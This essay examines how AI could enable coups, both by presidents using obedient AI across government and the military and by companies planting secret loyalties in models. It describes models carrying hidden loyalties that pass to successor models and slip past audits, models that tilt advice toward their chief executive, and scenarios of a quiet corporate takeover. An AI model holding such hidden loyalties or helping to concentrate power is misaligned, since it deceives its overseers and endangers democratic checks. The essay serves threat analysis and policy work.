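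### Singular loyalty in the civil service

Presidents have long found the civil service hard to command. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. The federal government has nearly 3 million employees, who can delay or misread instructions and often don't know what the president wants. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, thinks this practical difficulty has restrained presidents more than the Constitution has.

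A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues, and Rozenshtein describes how AI could remove that limit. A developer would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it predicted his preferences well. Agencies would then run every memo and recommendation through the model. It could predict his view on even a wetlands permit or the labelling of organic food, and staff could check a sample of its answers with him from time to time. American lawyers have argued for two centuries over the unitary executive theory, the claim that the Constitution puts the whole executive branch under the president's control. Rozenshtein argues that software could make it true in practice. The Supreme Court has also moved the law toward this theory. According to The UnPopulist, its Slaughter decision largely abandoned the precedent that had protected the heads of independent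 agencies from dismissal, with an exception for the Federal Reserve.

There is a good case for an obedient civil service, since unelected officials can otherwise quietly bury the policies of a president whom voters chose. Rozenshtein expects AI to make government faster and less biased, and he does not want to keep it out. But an obedient system would also follow orders that undermine voters' ability to choose again. Unless somebody prevents it, a model that speeds up farm permits on request will also search the tax records of opposition donors. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In their illustration, a popular president demands AI throughout the executive branch with only minimal legal checks. The press objects, and a court under pressure lets him proceed. Officials resign in protest, which helps him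 because he was going to replace them anyway.

Leaks would also largely stop. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists abuses that the public learned of because someone inside spoke up, including the My Lai massacre and the torture at Abu Ghraib. Government AI must keep secrets, so by default it will not report what it sees, and officials may learn to give it their most controversial work. Human subordinates also have personal reasons to refuse an illegal order that do not apply to AI. American law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse, and a future president may prosecute them if they obey.

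### Amodei's four tools

A government with obedient AI could use it for repression. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described four tools for this in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay he posted on his personal blog on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He worries about both states and AI companies using these tools, but more about states.

The first tool is fully autonomous weapons. Amodei imagines millions or even billions of armed drones, each with its own AI, and a stronger AI coordinating them all. Such a force could defeat a foreign army and follow every citizen around. The second is surveillance. AI would break into computer systems, read people's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright. It could also find disloyal groups while they were still small. The third is propaganda from a personal AI agent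 that has years of information about its user. The fourth is an AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the Prussian statesman. It would advise a leader on how best to use the other three.

Amodei thinks the US government could probably record conversations in public places on a massive scale, such as what people say to each other on a street corner, without violating the Constitution. In the past, no one could have sorted through the recordings. Suppose microphones picked up 20 minutes a day from each of 300 million people. Listening to each day's 100 million hours of sound in eight-hour shifts would take 12.5 million people, more than four times the federal workforce. AI could transcribe it all, compare it with other records and estimate the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

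Law enforcement could change in the same way, since a shortage of staff has limited it too. When the US Congress set harsh penalties, it expected prosecutors to ignore small offences. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each. A president could defend it by citing his constitutional duty to "take care" that the laws are executed. If the system treated every case alike, it might also answer objections about equal treatment. But a government that can punish nearly everybody for something can also choose whom to spare, so a critic with an old tax error would have good reason to keep quiet.

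Amodei's claim about propaganda is the least certain of the four. He notes that some people have already formed delusions or attachments through chatbots, and infers that far stronger systems could "essentially" brainwash most of a population. On AXRP, Davidson cited other evidence that AI persuades well, an experiment on a Reddit debating forum in which AI-written arguments scored near the top percentile. He was speaking from memory, though, and his interviewer understood that the researchers would not publish it. Making a nation accept repression is much harder than winning an argument with a stranger, but a government may not need to go that far. Rozenshtein points out that the First Amendment does not limit the US government's own speech, so a president could fill different people's feeds with different stories until they no longer agreed on the basic facts of a scandal.

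Amodei rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda inside democracies. He would allow autonomous weapons and strategic advice under strict safeguards, because he thinks democracies will need them against autocracies such as China. His company supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so this position is also convenient for it. The weapons he would allow are the ones that people could use most directly in a coup. He recognises this danger and says his main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

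### Dictators and elected leaders

A dictator and an elected president would need these tools for different things. The dictator has already removed the legal limits on his power, and only his dependence on the people around him still restrains him. AI would help him stay in power by watching the elite for plots and taking over the jobs that give its members leverage. Dictators already look for chances to weaken their own allies. Timoneda and co-authors argue that a failed coup gives a ruler an opening to concentrate power, while threats from outside the regime, such as an attempted assassination or the start of a civil war, do not. A ruler who no longer needed his allies would not have to wait for a failed coup to weaken them.

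An elected leader has to acquire power while other people can still stop him, and he must win votes or at least appear to, so strategic advice and propaganda are more valuable to him at first than weapons. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. These systems help his party win landslides. He watches the population and prosecutes opponents selectively, then stages a cyberattack on his own country, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can resist effectively. AI could also make governments less accountable to voters. Countries that depend on oil revenue tend to have less accountable governments because their rulers do not depend on taxing citizens, and taxes on AI companies could have the same effect.

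### Why coups fail, and why democracies have few

The largest registry of coups, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, covers 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. It classes 472 as realised coups, 408 as attempts and 281 as conspiracies. Of the 880 that went beyond conspiracy, 54 per cent succeeded. A random general's chances are probably lower, because plotters tend to act when they expect to win, and many conspiracies that came to nothing must have stayed secret.

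Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, drawing on eight datasets that often disagreed. He defines self-coups as rapid, illegal power grabs by sitting national leaders. Researchers writing in Asia Times after the South Korean crisis of December 2024 counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, or about one every 21 months. Over half targeted the courts or the legislature, and around 40 per cent openly tried to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Goldsmith's count excludes incremental takeovers, the kind that AI in the civil service would help most.

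Political scientists have long reported that democracies become very safe once they are rich and old enough. The essay *South Korea* gives two of the usual thresholds, the income of Argentina in 1975 and about twenty years of democracy. Davidson and colleagues give a more direct reason, which is that soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

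South Korea was well past both thresholds when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. According to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, special forces went to the National Assembly, and Yoon himself told them to block the vote to lift martial law. The Speaker climbed a wall to get in. The members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to lift martial law, and at about 4:30 a.m. Yoon said he would rescind it.

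The vote alone could not have stopped Yoon, because parliament can demand that a president cancel martial law but cannot veto it, as OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025) explains. His attempt also failed because the military was reluctant to use force, which the political scientist Kang Won-taek traces partly to the memory of May 1980, when military rulers violently suppressed protesters in Gwangju. Crowds quickly confronted the troops, and Yoon was unpopular and faced a strong opposition, according to the analysis on ArcaMax. One case cannot show which of these factors mattered most, but it does show that a democracy's wealth and age don't prevent a leader from trying to seize power. This is especially true of a leader who has spent years politicising the security services, as GIGA (2025) describes.

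If machines loyal only to the president had replaced the special forces, the vote would probably not have taken place. They would not have remembered 1980 or had any reason to hesitate in front of a crowd. Machines told to obey both the law and the president would have had to decide, within a couple of hours, whether martial law allowed him to close the chamber. The historical record of safe democracies covers only countries with human soldiers. Prosperity or habit may account for part of their safety, but if that protection works mainly through the soldiers, it will not carry over to an automated army.

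### How far automation has gone

No army is close to replacing its soldiers. Amodei noted in January 2026 that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. But Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, the US Defense Department's system for analysing video, can now do what once took 2,000. An AI-controlled F-16 has also fought human pilots successfully in mock dogfights. The department has procedures for developing autonomous lethal weapons, and in July 2025 it awarded AI contracts worth $800 million, less than a thousandth of annual US defence spending.

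Maven is more relevant to the concern about coups than the F-16 is, even though it doesn't fire weapons. If 20 analysts do the work of 2,000, 1,980 fewer people see what the army is watching and could object to it.

Civilian agencies have adopted more AI, though it is hard to tell how much work it does. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, cites the US government's inventory of 13 April 2026, which lists 3,611 uses of AI, including 1,818 that agencies had deployed or were piloting. An entry can be anything from a chatbot for staff to a system that ranks suspects, so we can't tell from the total how many officials AI has replaced. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch, and that governments are slow to adopt software. They also argue that many of the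 dangers do not depend on future inventions. For example, in a second round of emails, DOGE asked employees what they had achieved that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein thinks the same software could search all of employees' messages to assess their loyalty.

China has gone further with surveillance and propaganda. Amodei cites its use of AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs. Rozenshtein describes leaked documents showing that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, built a system that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies, and that the government has used it against protest movements in Hong Kong. So far, governments have mostly used AI to watch, sort and persuade people. Physical force still needs people nearly everywhere, so for now a leader can use AI to prepare an executive coup but would need human soldiers to enforce it.

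### Which checks would still work

A president trying to seize power would have to get past courts, officers, the legislature and, in a federal country, the state governments. All of these have stopped leaders before, but they work in different ways, and some depend entirely on people refusing to cooperate.

| Check | What it depends on | If AI takes over the executive's work |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officers | Their refusal | Disappears, unless the AI refuses |
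| Officials and whistleblowers | Their refusal, or a leak | Disappears, unless the AI refuses or reports |
| Courts | Judges to rule, officials to comply | Rulings continue, but compliance depends on the AI |
| Legislature | Members to vote, officials to apply the vote | Votes continue, but their effect depends on the AI |
| State governments | Their own staff, police and election offices | Survives as long as they keep their own |

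Courts and legislatures can still make decisions even if nobody in the executive refuses an order, but a court ruling has no effect until someone carries it out. When a president defies a ruling, that depends on officials who side with the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that AI could complete an unlawful action across the whole country before a court could issue an order against it, leaving the victims to seek compensation afterwards. Congress is even slower because its members have to agree first, and a president can veto limits on his own AI.

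Federalism holds up better because, in the United States, the states run elections and employ their own police, so a president cannot automate those jobs by buying software for federal agencies. This check still depends on a governor's willingness to refuse, but the president did not hire the governor and cannot replace them. Federalism protects vote counting more than it protects anyone from an army, since no state police force could resist one.

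Automation could even strengthen some checks if legislators acted in time. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could build government AI that automatically complies with court orders, or that reports abuses to Congress. Unlike a human whistleblower, such a system would have no career to lose. But the executive would normally control its updates, and any update could remove these safeguards.

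The moment of installation is therefore especially important. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive should need congressional approval before it puts advanced AI into the functions most open to abuse. A president could try to ignore that requirement too, but the army and the ministries would still be full of people, and he would need their help to install the AI.

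## How a company could do it, and what it lacks

An AI company has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to a president. Its executives already have the most capable models, the people who know how to build them and the data centres to run them on. But they have no army or police, they cannot tax or arrest anyone, and hardly anybody outside the company thinks they have a right to give orders. Even so, a company might be able to seize power, not just become very rich and influential.

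### The argument that only governments can seize power

The argument has three steps:

1. Seizing a state takes armed force, and it takes people who obey.
2. Only states command armed force and general obedience.
3. Therefore a company cannot seize a state.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and history mostly supports them. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that private companies have rarely brought governments down, and that the cases have normally involved rich American companies in very poor countries. His example is the fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic", but the country's military still carried it out. The best-known exception is the English East India Company, which conquered much of India with its own army.

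Arms manufacturers are a better comparison for AI companies, because modern armies would be far weaker without their products. Davidson knows of none that has used its weapons to take power, and he gives two reasons. The weapons need soldiers to operate them, and those soldiers are trained by the military and committed to the rule of law. Armies also buy from several manufacturers, so a plot would require all of them to collude. Mercenary companies have their own soldiers, but Davidson could not think of a successful mercenary coup either. Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Wagner fighters marched towards Moscow in 2023, gave up on the way.

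Autonomous weapons could remove both obstacles. When a drone needs no operator, the company that builds it supplies the soldier as well as the weapon. If one company's AI is so far ahead that it designs most of the army's machines, no other supplier's refusal would matter. The state would still own the machines and keep them on its bases. But it would command them only if their software obeyed it, and the company would know more about that software than the generals would.

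Someone can also seize power without any force of their own. If they control what a president decides, they don't need their own army, because the existing one already obeys the president. Force still matters in such a case, since people comply with the president's decisions partly because the state can enforce them.

The argument that a company cannot seize a state holds only if the state's soldiers and officials would refuse to help, its machines obey no one else, and its leaders can judge the company's claims for themselves. Advanced AI could undermine each of these conditions.

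### Secret loyalty

Somebody has to plant a secret loyalty on purpose. Researchers call the person or group it serves the principal. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two ways such loyalties vary. One is how widely the loyalty is active, from a single narrow trigger to a constant assessment of the situation. The other is how freely the model acts on it, from one action fixed in advance to anything it judges useful. A loyalty that could support a coup would probably have to be broad in both respects, because nobody can specify years ahead what a seizure of power will require.

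Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely source of secret loyalties in AI, and describe how one could spread from a company into the state. The company first replaces the people who develop its models with AI that obeys management. The chief executive then tells this AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models pass the loyalty on to the successors they develop, and eventually the army buys systems designed by the company's AI. The executive has to give the incriminating order only once, inside his own company, perhaps long before the army begins testing. If the army examined only the finished product, it would be looking for something that several generations of AI had worked to hide. If the company were far enough ahead, it might also be the only organisation with the expertise to vet its own AI.

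A long chain also gives the plan more chances to fail. If, for illustration, each generation has a 90% chance of passing the loyalty on intact, the chance that it survives five handovers is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A highly capable AI might do much better, but each new generation gives outsiders another model to test.

On AXRP, Davidson described further technical obstacles. He expects an army to use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, rather than give a company's general-purpose model direct control of its drones. The company's AI would have to design those systems so that one person could ultimately control them all. Contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for tampering because they worry about foreign spies. Davidson thinks the task may be impossible.

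Evidence of the plot would also be hard to erase. If a copy of an old model survives, someone may examine it five years later with a better test and find the loyalty, and records of the training data could also reveal it. A president who openly demands obedient AI has much less to hide. Davidson suspects that for most of the period in which AI is rapidly improving itself, an executive who asked whether he could get away with a secret loyalty would be told he might well be caught.

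States and company insiders also face different penalties for tampering with AI systems. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists diplomatic damage and possible sanctions for a state, and criminal prosecution for an insider. It also describes insiders as limited to their own access and expertise. That fits a disgruntled engineer better than a chief executive, who can order other people to give him access. A state could also plant a secret loyalty in a model by breaking into the company's network or recruiting an insider, so a secretly loyal model would not necessarily serve the company that built it.

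The evidence so far is mixed on whether auditors could find a secret loyalty. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, had it audited in a blind game and analysed eight auditing techniques. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours and an AI agent to investigate them. The audits' success rate varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models, and training a model more thoroughly not to confess made it harder to audit. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question a model and did not know whom it served missed a planted loyalty that checks of the training data detected.

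Auditors' access therefore matters a great deal, and the company decides how much they get unless a law does. In these experiments, researchers also hid something from other researchers who had broadly similar tools. A company whose AI was years ahead of its auditors' AI would be much harder to catch. But an executive today would have to rely on methods that nobody has shown to work against a determined audit with full access.

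There is also evidence that models can favour somebody without anyone having planned it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models from different laboratories as advisers to a fictional company, asking them whether it should invest in projects with immediate costs and later payoffs. Over 5,757 trials, the models tended to shift their advice towards what benefited the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

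Even a slight bias towards an AI's maker could matter if every ministry used that AI for advice, though none of these models was carrying out a plot and biased investment advice is far less serious than a coup. Hadshar notes that such a bias could arise because nobody thought carefully about how the training might skew the advice. That would make wrongdoing harder to prove, since investigators would find no order to make the AI loyal to its maker.

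### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Companies can get it more easily than governments can. A president who wants sole use of the best AI has to intervene forcefully in its development, whereas a company that trains a new model has sole use of it until it decides to share it. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in April 2025 that companies were already using models internally for months before releasing them, and that no rule required them to disclose how capable those models were.

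A lead of a few months means more when progress is fast. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a company three months ahead of its competitors has a lead worth 30 months of progress at the old rate. If its competitors get the same acceleration three months later, they will still be three months behind, and during that time they will face a company with technology that would once have taken them two and a half years to develop.

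Davidson and colleagues expect access to frontier AI models to narrow in two ways. Fewer companies will be able to afford to develop them, because training costs are rising quickly while supplying a finished model to one more customer costs little. They cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Access may also narrow inside each company. Staff currently use versions with few restrictions for their research. Once AI does the research, the company can say that most employees no longer need such access, while the chief executive insists on keeping his own.

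Executives with sole access to the AI could use it to plan political strategy, look for weaknesses in government computers, or develop weapons. Davidson told AXRP that he was unsure whether this would be enough for a coup unless other institutions were also using loyal AI. The most obvious plan would be to ask the AI how to get those institutions to adopt it. Otherwise, the plotters would need something closer to science fiction, such as a few automated factories that quickly produced weapons far better than the army's. Nobody knows how much superhuman intelligence could achieve with a small amount of physical equipment, so it is unclear how plausible this is.

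In September 2026, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The restriction has a good safety reason, since public access to powerful hacking tools could do great harm, but it also means that a few people can use capabilities that most customers and competitors cannot. The restriction is public, though, and a conspiracy would be hard to hide among a group of testers. It would be more worrying if only executives had access and nobody outside the company knew what the model could do.

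Competition between companies gives more reason for optimism. Epoch AI found that the lead in AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. An executive who planned to use a technological lead against the state would have had very little time before a rival caught up. But the count can include only models whose abilities outsiders know about, so it may miss a lead that a company keeps secret. It also covers a period when people still did much of the work of developing AI. If AI takes over that work and each model speeds up the development of the next, the leader may become harder to catch.

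That acceleration may not happen, or may soon fade. Hadshar adds that more companies could reach the frontier if the computation used to run models comes to matter more than expensive training. As long as companies compete for customers, they have a commercial reason to sell their best models instead of keeping them for their executives.

### Wealth

A company could also become too rich for the state to control, which Hadshar calls "outgrowing the world". A temporary monopoly on advanced AI might earn it trillions of dollars a year, which it could invest in factories, robots and new technology.

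How long would it take to outgrow everyone else? Suppose a company produces 1 per cent of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. Its output starts at 1/99 of everyone else's, and each year that ratio rises by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94. The company equals the rest of the world after t years, where

(2/1.03)^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(2/1.03) ≈ 6.9.

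To hold 99 per cent of world output, the company must produce 99 times as much as everyone else combined. Growing from equal output to 99 times as much takes as long as growing from 1/99 to equal output, so the company reaches 99 per cent after about 13.8 years.

| Year | Company's output | Everyone else's output | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 115 | 22% |
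| 7 | 128 | 122 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 133 | 89% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 150 | 99% |

Nobody else becomes poorer in this example. The rest of the world produces about 50% more after 14 years than it did at the start, so people who looked only at their own incomes might not notice a threat. For the first three years, the company's share is also smaller than those of several large countries.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes extraordinary growth. World output in year 14 would be about 165 times its level in year 0. Software might improve that quickly, but mines, power stations and factories would have to keep up. If the company grew by 30 per cent a year instead, which would still be remarkable for a business of that size, it would need about 20 years to produce as much as the rest of the world and 39 to produce 99 per cent of world output.

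The example also assumes that the benefits of AI stay inside one company. In practice, the company would enrich its suppliers of chips, land and electricity, and its customers would use AI to expand their own businesses. If this raised growth in the rest of the world to 50 per cent a year, the company would need 16 years to produce half of world output and 32 to produce 99 per cent. If everyone else also doubled their output every year, its share would stay at 1 per cent. If the company had the benefits to itself for only three years and then grew at the same rate as everyone else, its share would stop at about 7 per cent.

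Demand would become a problem too. After about seven years the company would produce more than everyone else combined, so it could not sell most of its output to them for goods of equal value. It would have to use a growing share of its output to build more factories and robots for itself. An automated company may be able to do that, but it would no longer be an ordinary business that gets rich by serving customers.

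The state could also intervene. If it taxed away half of each year's growth, the company would grow by 50 per cent a year and need about 12 years to match the rest of the world. Regulators could split the company up long before then. Much of a company's wealth consists of shares, contracts and patents, which have value only because courts enforce them. A company that openly defied the government would put that wealth at risk.

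To seize power, a rich company would therefore have to turn its money into influence over the state or into force. Influence is easier, because a government that drew most of its taxes from AI companies would, as Hadshar points out, have a strong reason to serve them. Force would require the company to convert its factories. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its employees with AI, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge industrial base of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive, who may have done nothing clearly illegal until then, has the robots produce a force of tiny drones and uses it against senior officials.

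Wealth is the slowest and least certain route, at least on its own, because so much has to go right. It is also visible, since a company with a fifth of world output would show up in national statistics. A government would have several years to respond, but it might not act while the company was paying for the country's schools and army.

### A chief executive who takes over quietly

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published a fictional scenario that combines several of these routes, in which a chief executive takes over the world. It begins in July 2027 at OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the world in AI and uses hundreds of thousands of AI copies to write its software. In August the chief executive has the company's AI made secretly loyal to himself, without anyone else at OpenBrain knowing.

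Later that year the president sets up an oversight committee. The chief executive becomes one of several people with a say, and he loses his special access to the AI. But the intervention comes too late to protect the state, because the AI is already loyal to him and every later version inherits that loyalty. In early 2028 the government pools the country's computing power in a single project, and OpenBrain's AI runs on all of it. Rival executives suspect something, but officials dismiss their warnings as envy. Because of the race with China, the government won't consider using anything but the best system.

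The AI then spreads through the economy, the government and the army. It improves the chief executive's reputation and quietly harms his rivals. A politician close to him wins the presidency in 2028 and makes him a special adviser. By then he could probably carry out a military coup, but he doesn't need to. He replaces the president's other advisers with his own people and ends up like a Japanese shogun, who ruled while the emperor kept the title. Chinese diplomats negotiate with him first, and the two presidents meet afterwards for the ceremony.

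In this story, the state does nearly everything that would normally require force. The government sidelines the other AI companies, and the army chooses to adopt the AI. The chief executive wins because officials trust a system that serves him. The story directly challenges the claim that a company needs its own army, but it also shows how much the chief executive depends on the government to keep making the decisions he wants.

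The scenario assumes a power-hungry chief executive, AI whose goals developers can set but nobody can reliably check, and a commanding lead for one company and one country. The lead has changed 17 times since early 2024, which so far counts against the last assumption.

Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if AI does not itself take over, there is a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator. If the chance of an AI takeover were 50 per cent, for example, the overall probability would be 1 to 10 per cent. The group says its estimate would be higher if it included small groups of conspirators.

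The group also thinks an appropriately concerned government could stop company insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing harmful goals of its own. It considers a takeover by a chief executive less likely if alignment proves so difficult that the government has to slow development, because officials would then be watching the companies closely.

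### How three sources rank companies and states

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranks AI companies fourth as a risk, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling the companies "the next tier of risk", because they control data centres, train the models and have daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of users. He ranks them below states because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what a company would have to do to build a repressive system would be illegal, or at least very suspicious.

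Amodei runs an AI company, so he has an obvious interest in ranking companies as the lesser threat, and he says it is awkward for him to discuss the question. But his reasoning does not depend on trusting him, because it rests on who already has access to AI, political power and a history of repression. By those standards China's government ranks above any company, since it already runs a surveillance state and employs the people who enforce it.

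Davidson and colleagues rank the threats differently depending on the route. They expect secret loyalties to come mainly from company leaders, while a head of state has a stronger claim to AI that openly obeys one person. Davidson told AXRP that companies get exclusive access to AI capabilities without trying, but they have to keep their AI's loyalties secret and somehow get that AI into the army. He sees a company coup as more speculative than an executive one because it has so little precedent, and he thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at very large risk of an executive coup.

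Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup of any kind in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He reached it roughly by supposing that two difficult steps each had a 40 per cent chance, which gives 16 per cent. While explaining this, he wondered whether the figure should be higher, because either a company or the president could attempt a coup. His estimate isn't comparable with the AI Futures Project's range, which covers only chief executives and concerns effective control of the world rather than of one country.

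The AI Futures Project gives no matching estimate for heads of state, so its work doesn't show that it considers companies more dangerous. It says the person who takes over could instead be the American or Chinese head of state. It wrote about a chief executive because someone in that position would be well placed to take over if the future depended mainly on AI.

How a company's chances compare with a government's depends largely on how far superhuman AI can make up for not having a state. If the AI can win over officials and shape what the public believes, a company needs little else, and whoever controls the AI's training has the best chance. But if power still depends mostly on police stations, courts and people's habit of obeying them, the government has a large advantage. The timing also differs, because governments can already use modest AI for surveillance, while a company would need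 AI that is either much more capable than any that exists today or in use throughout the state.

### Arresting the executives and cutting the power

The state can use force to stop a company that tries any of these three routes. Police can arrest an executive without understanding his software, and would probably do so the same day if he openly announced that he was taking over the country. The government can also cut the power to data centres, which are large buildings at known addresses and need enormous amounts of electricity. No AI company can prevent either today.

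This strong objection rules out most crude versions of a company coup, but it works only if the government knows what is happening. In the AI Futures scenario, the police could have ended the plot in August 2027 with a single arrest, but nobody had told them about it. If a company instead grew rich lawfully, the police would have no grounds to arrest anyone. Legislators would first have to pass a law, and they might disagree for years about whether they needed one.

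Arresting the executive may not be enough either. A secretly loyal system could keep serving him while he was in prison, for example by advising officials to release him. The government would have to shut down or replace the system, which becomes harder the more the government relies on the company. If the same AI runs hospitals, payments and air defence, disconnecting it would hurt the country immediately, while the danger from the company would still only be suspected. The decision would be easier if a competitor had a nearly equal model that officials could switch to within weeks.

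An arrest also depends on who carries it out. As long as human police officers and soldiers enforce the law, the company cannot stop them from obeying a court order. If the state has automated those jobs with systems that the company designed, the systems may follow someone else's instructions instead. The objection is therefore strongest now and would weaken as the government handed more of its work to the company's AI. An executive who wanted power would have good reason to avoid confrontation until that had happened, and to make himself as useful to the government as he could in the meantime.

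## How companies and governments could combine

A president who lacks the best AI and a company head who lacks soldiers and the right to give orders could get what they need much faster from each other. Trying to acquire it alone could take years, and someone might notice.

Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and technology companies can both gain at once, which researchers miss when they treat the two as opponents and assume only one can win, as they often do. A government subsidises a company to stay ahead of a rival country, and the company's products make the government's police and army more effective. If both become stronger at once, courts, legislatures and competitors become weaker by comparison.

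A company and a government could combine in three ways. Their leaders could strike a bargain, trading favours while each keeps control of their own organisation. The company could also capture the state, or the state could capture the company, leaving the captured side with only its formal authority.

### A bargain between leaders

In a bargain, the company could supply models that put the president's orders above the law, and perhaps early access to its best systems. The president could offer contracts, protection from antitrust cases, or first claim on chips and electricity in return. Singh and Reuel list antitrust protection and priority access to chips and energy among the ordinary ways governments support AI companies. An outsider who saw only these benefits could not tell whether the company had given anything improper in exchange.

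A company and a government may together attempt a seizure of power that neither would attempt alone. Suppose each leader values sole power at 100, failure at 0 and the present position at 40, so acting alone is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. Each has a 20 per cent chance alone, so neither tries. Together they have a 70 per cent chance, and each values shared power at 70, so the joint attempt is worth 0.7 × 70 = 49 to each, more than the present 40. These numbers are invented, but the result only requires that each partner has what the other needs.

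The bargain is also fragile. If each partner thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the other will get rid of him afterwards, the attempt is worth only 0.75 × 49, or about 37, and neither goes ahead. Such fears would be reasonable, because a president who had escaped the courts could imprison the executive, and no judge would enforce the executive's contract. The executive might protect himself by making the models secretly loyal to him, but that would give the president reason to fear him.

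A deal between a government and a company can do harm even if neither side discusses a coup. If a president wants obedient AI and a company wants a ten-year contract, they can make a deal for ordinary reasons, and any later president will inherit the obedient AI.

### How a company could capture a state

A company's capture of a state would probably begin with officials relying on its AI for good advice. For example, a finance ministry might start using one company's AI because it forecasts better than the ministry's own economists. The ministry might then stop replacing economists who retire, and after a few years nobody there could forecast without the AI. Officials who wanted a second opinion might consult another product without getting an independent check, because it was built on the same model.

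In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that a company with a big lead would probably become one of the only suppliers of government systems. If those systems were secretly loyal to its chief executive, he might never need to take over a radio station, because he could have them ignore some orders and follow others.

Elections could continue in such a country but decide very little. Hadshar described a country where small groups within the parties choose the candidates and increasingly leave the choice to AI from large technology companies. The AI is biased, so the candidates approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job any more, and voters pick whoever offers the most generous state payments. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. She pointed out that Russia also holds elections without being a democracy.

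A government that depended on AI companies for tax revenue would find them harder to resist. If the companies paid 60 per cent of its taxes and threatened to move a quarter of their business abroad, it would stand to lose 15 per cent of its tax revenue, which few finance ministers could accept. If they paid only 2 per cent, the same threat would put 0.5 per cent at risk. Some countries already depend heavily on technology companies. Singh and Reuel report that the technology industry produced 17.7 per cent of Singapore's GDP in 2024, and they think this could let AI companies deter strict oversight merely by threatening to leave.

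A company can move its headquarters and profits abroad much more easily than its data centres, and a desperate government may seize the data centres by force. In the 1970s, several oil-producing countries nationalised foreign oil companies even though oil already funded much of their government spending. A government that depends on one industry may therefore end up controlling it. Its ability to do so depends partly on whether officials could run the industry without its owners. Officials learned to run oil fields, but they might find it much harder to run AI that they didn't understand.

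### Apex AI and Project Fortress

Reliance on advice and dependence on taxes combine in Hadshar's fictional scenario about a company called Apex AI. In 2029 Apex develops AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and its systems start improving very quickly. Its competitors, some of them in China, follow within months. The US government fears that China will use its industrial base to overtake the United States, so it puts all American AI development under Project Fortress, which is run by a classified Oversight Council of government officials and laboratory executives. Apex uses its early lead to secure three of the council's nine seats, and it also provides the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers.

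Apex needs the votes of at least two of the other six members for a majority, so it can win most decisions even if each of the six usually opposes it. If each voted by tossing a coin, Apex would win 89 per cent of the time, because it would lose only when fewer than two sided with it. If the six were sceptical and each sided with Apex one time in five, it would win about 34 per cent of the time. If its AI advisers then raised each member's chance of agreeing to two in five, Apex would win about 77 per cent of the time.

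This calculation assumes the members decide independently. If they all relied on the same advice and always voted together, Apex's success rate would rise only from 20 to 40 per cent, though it would still double without any change in membership.

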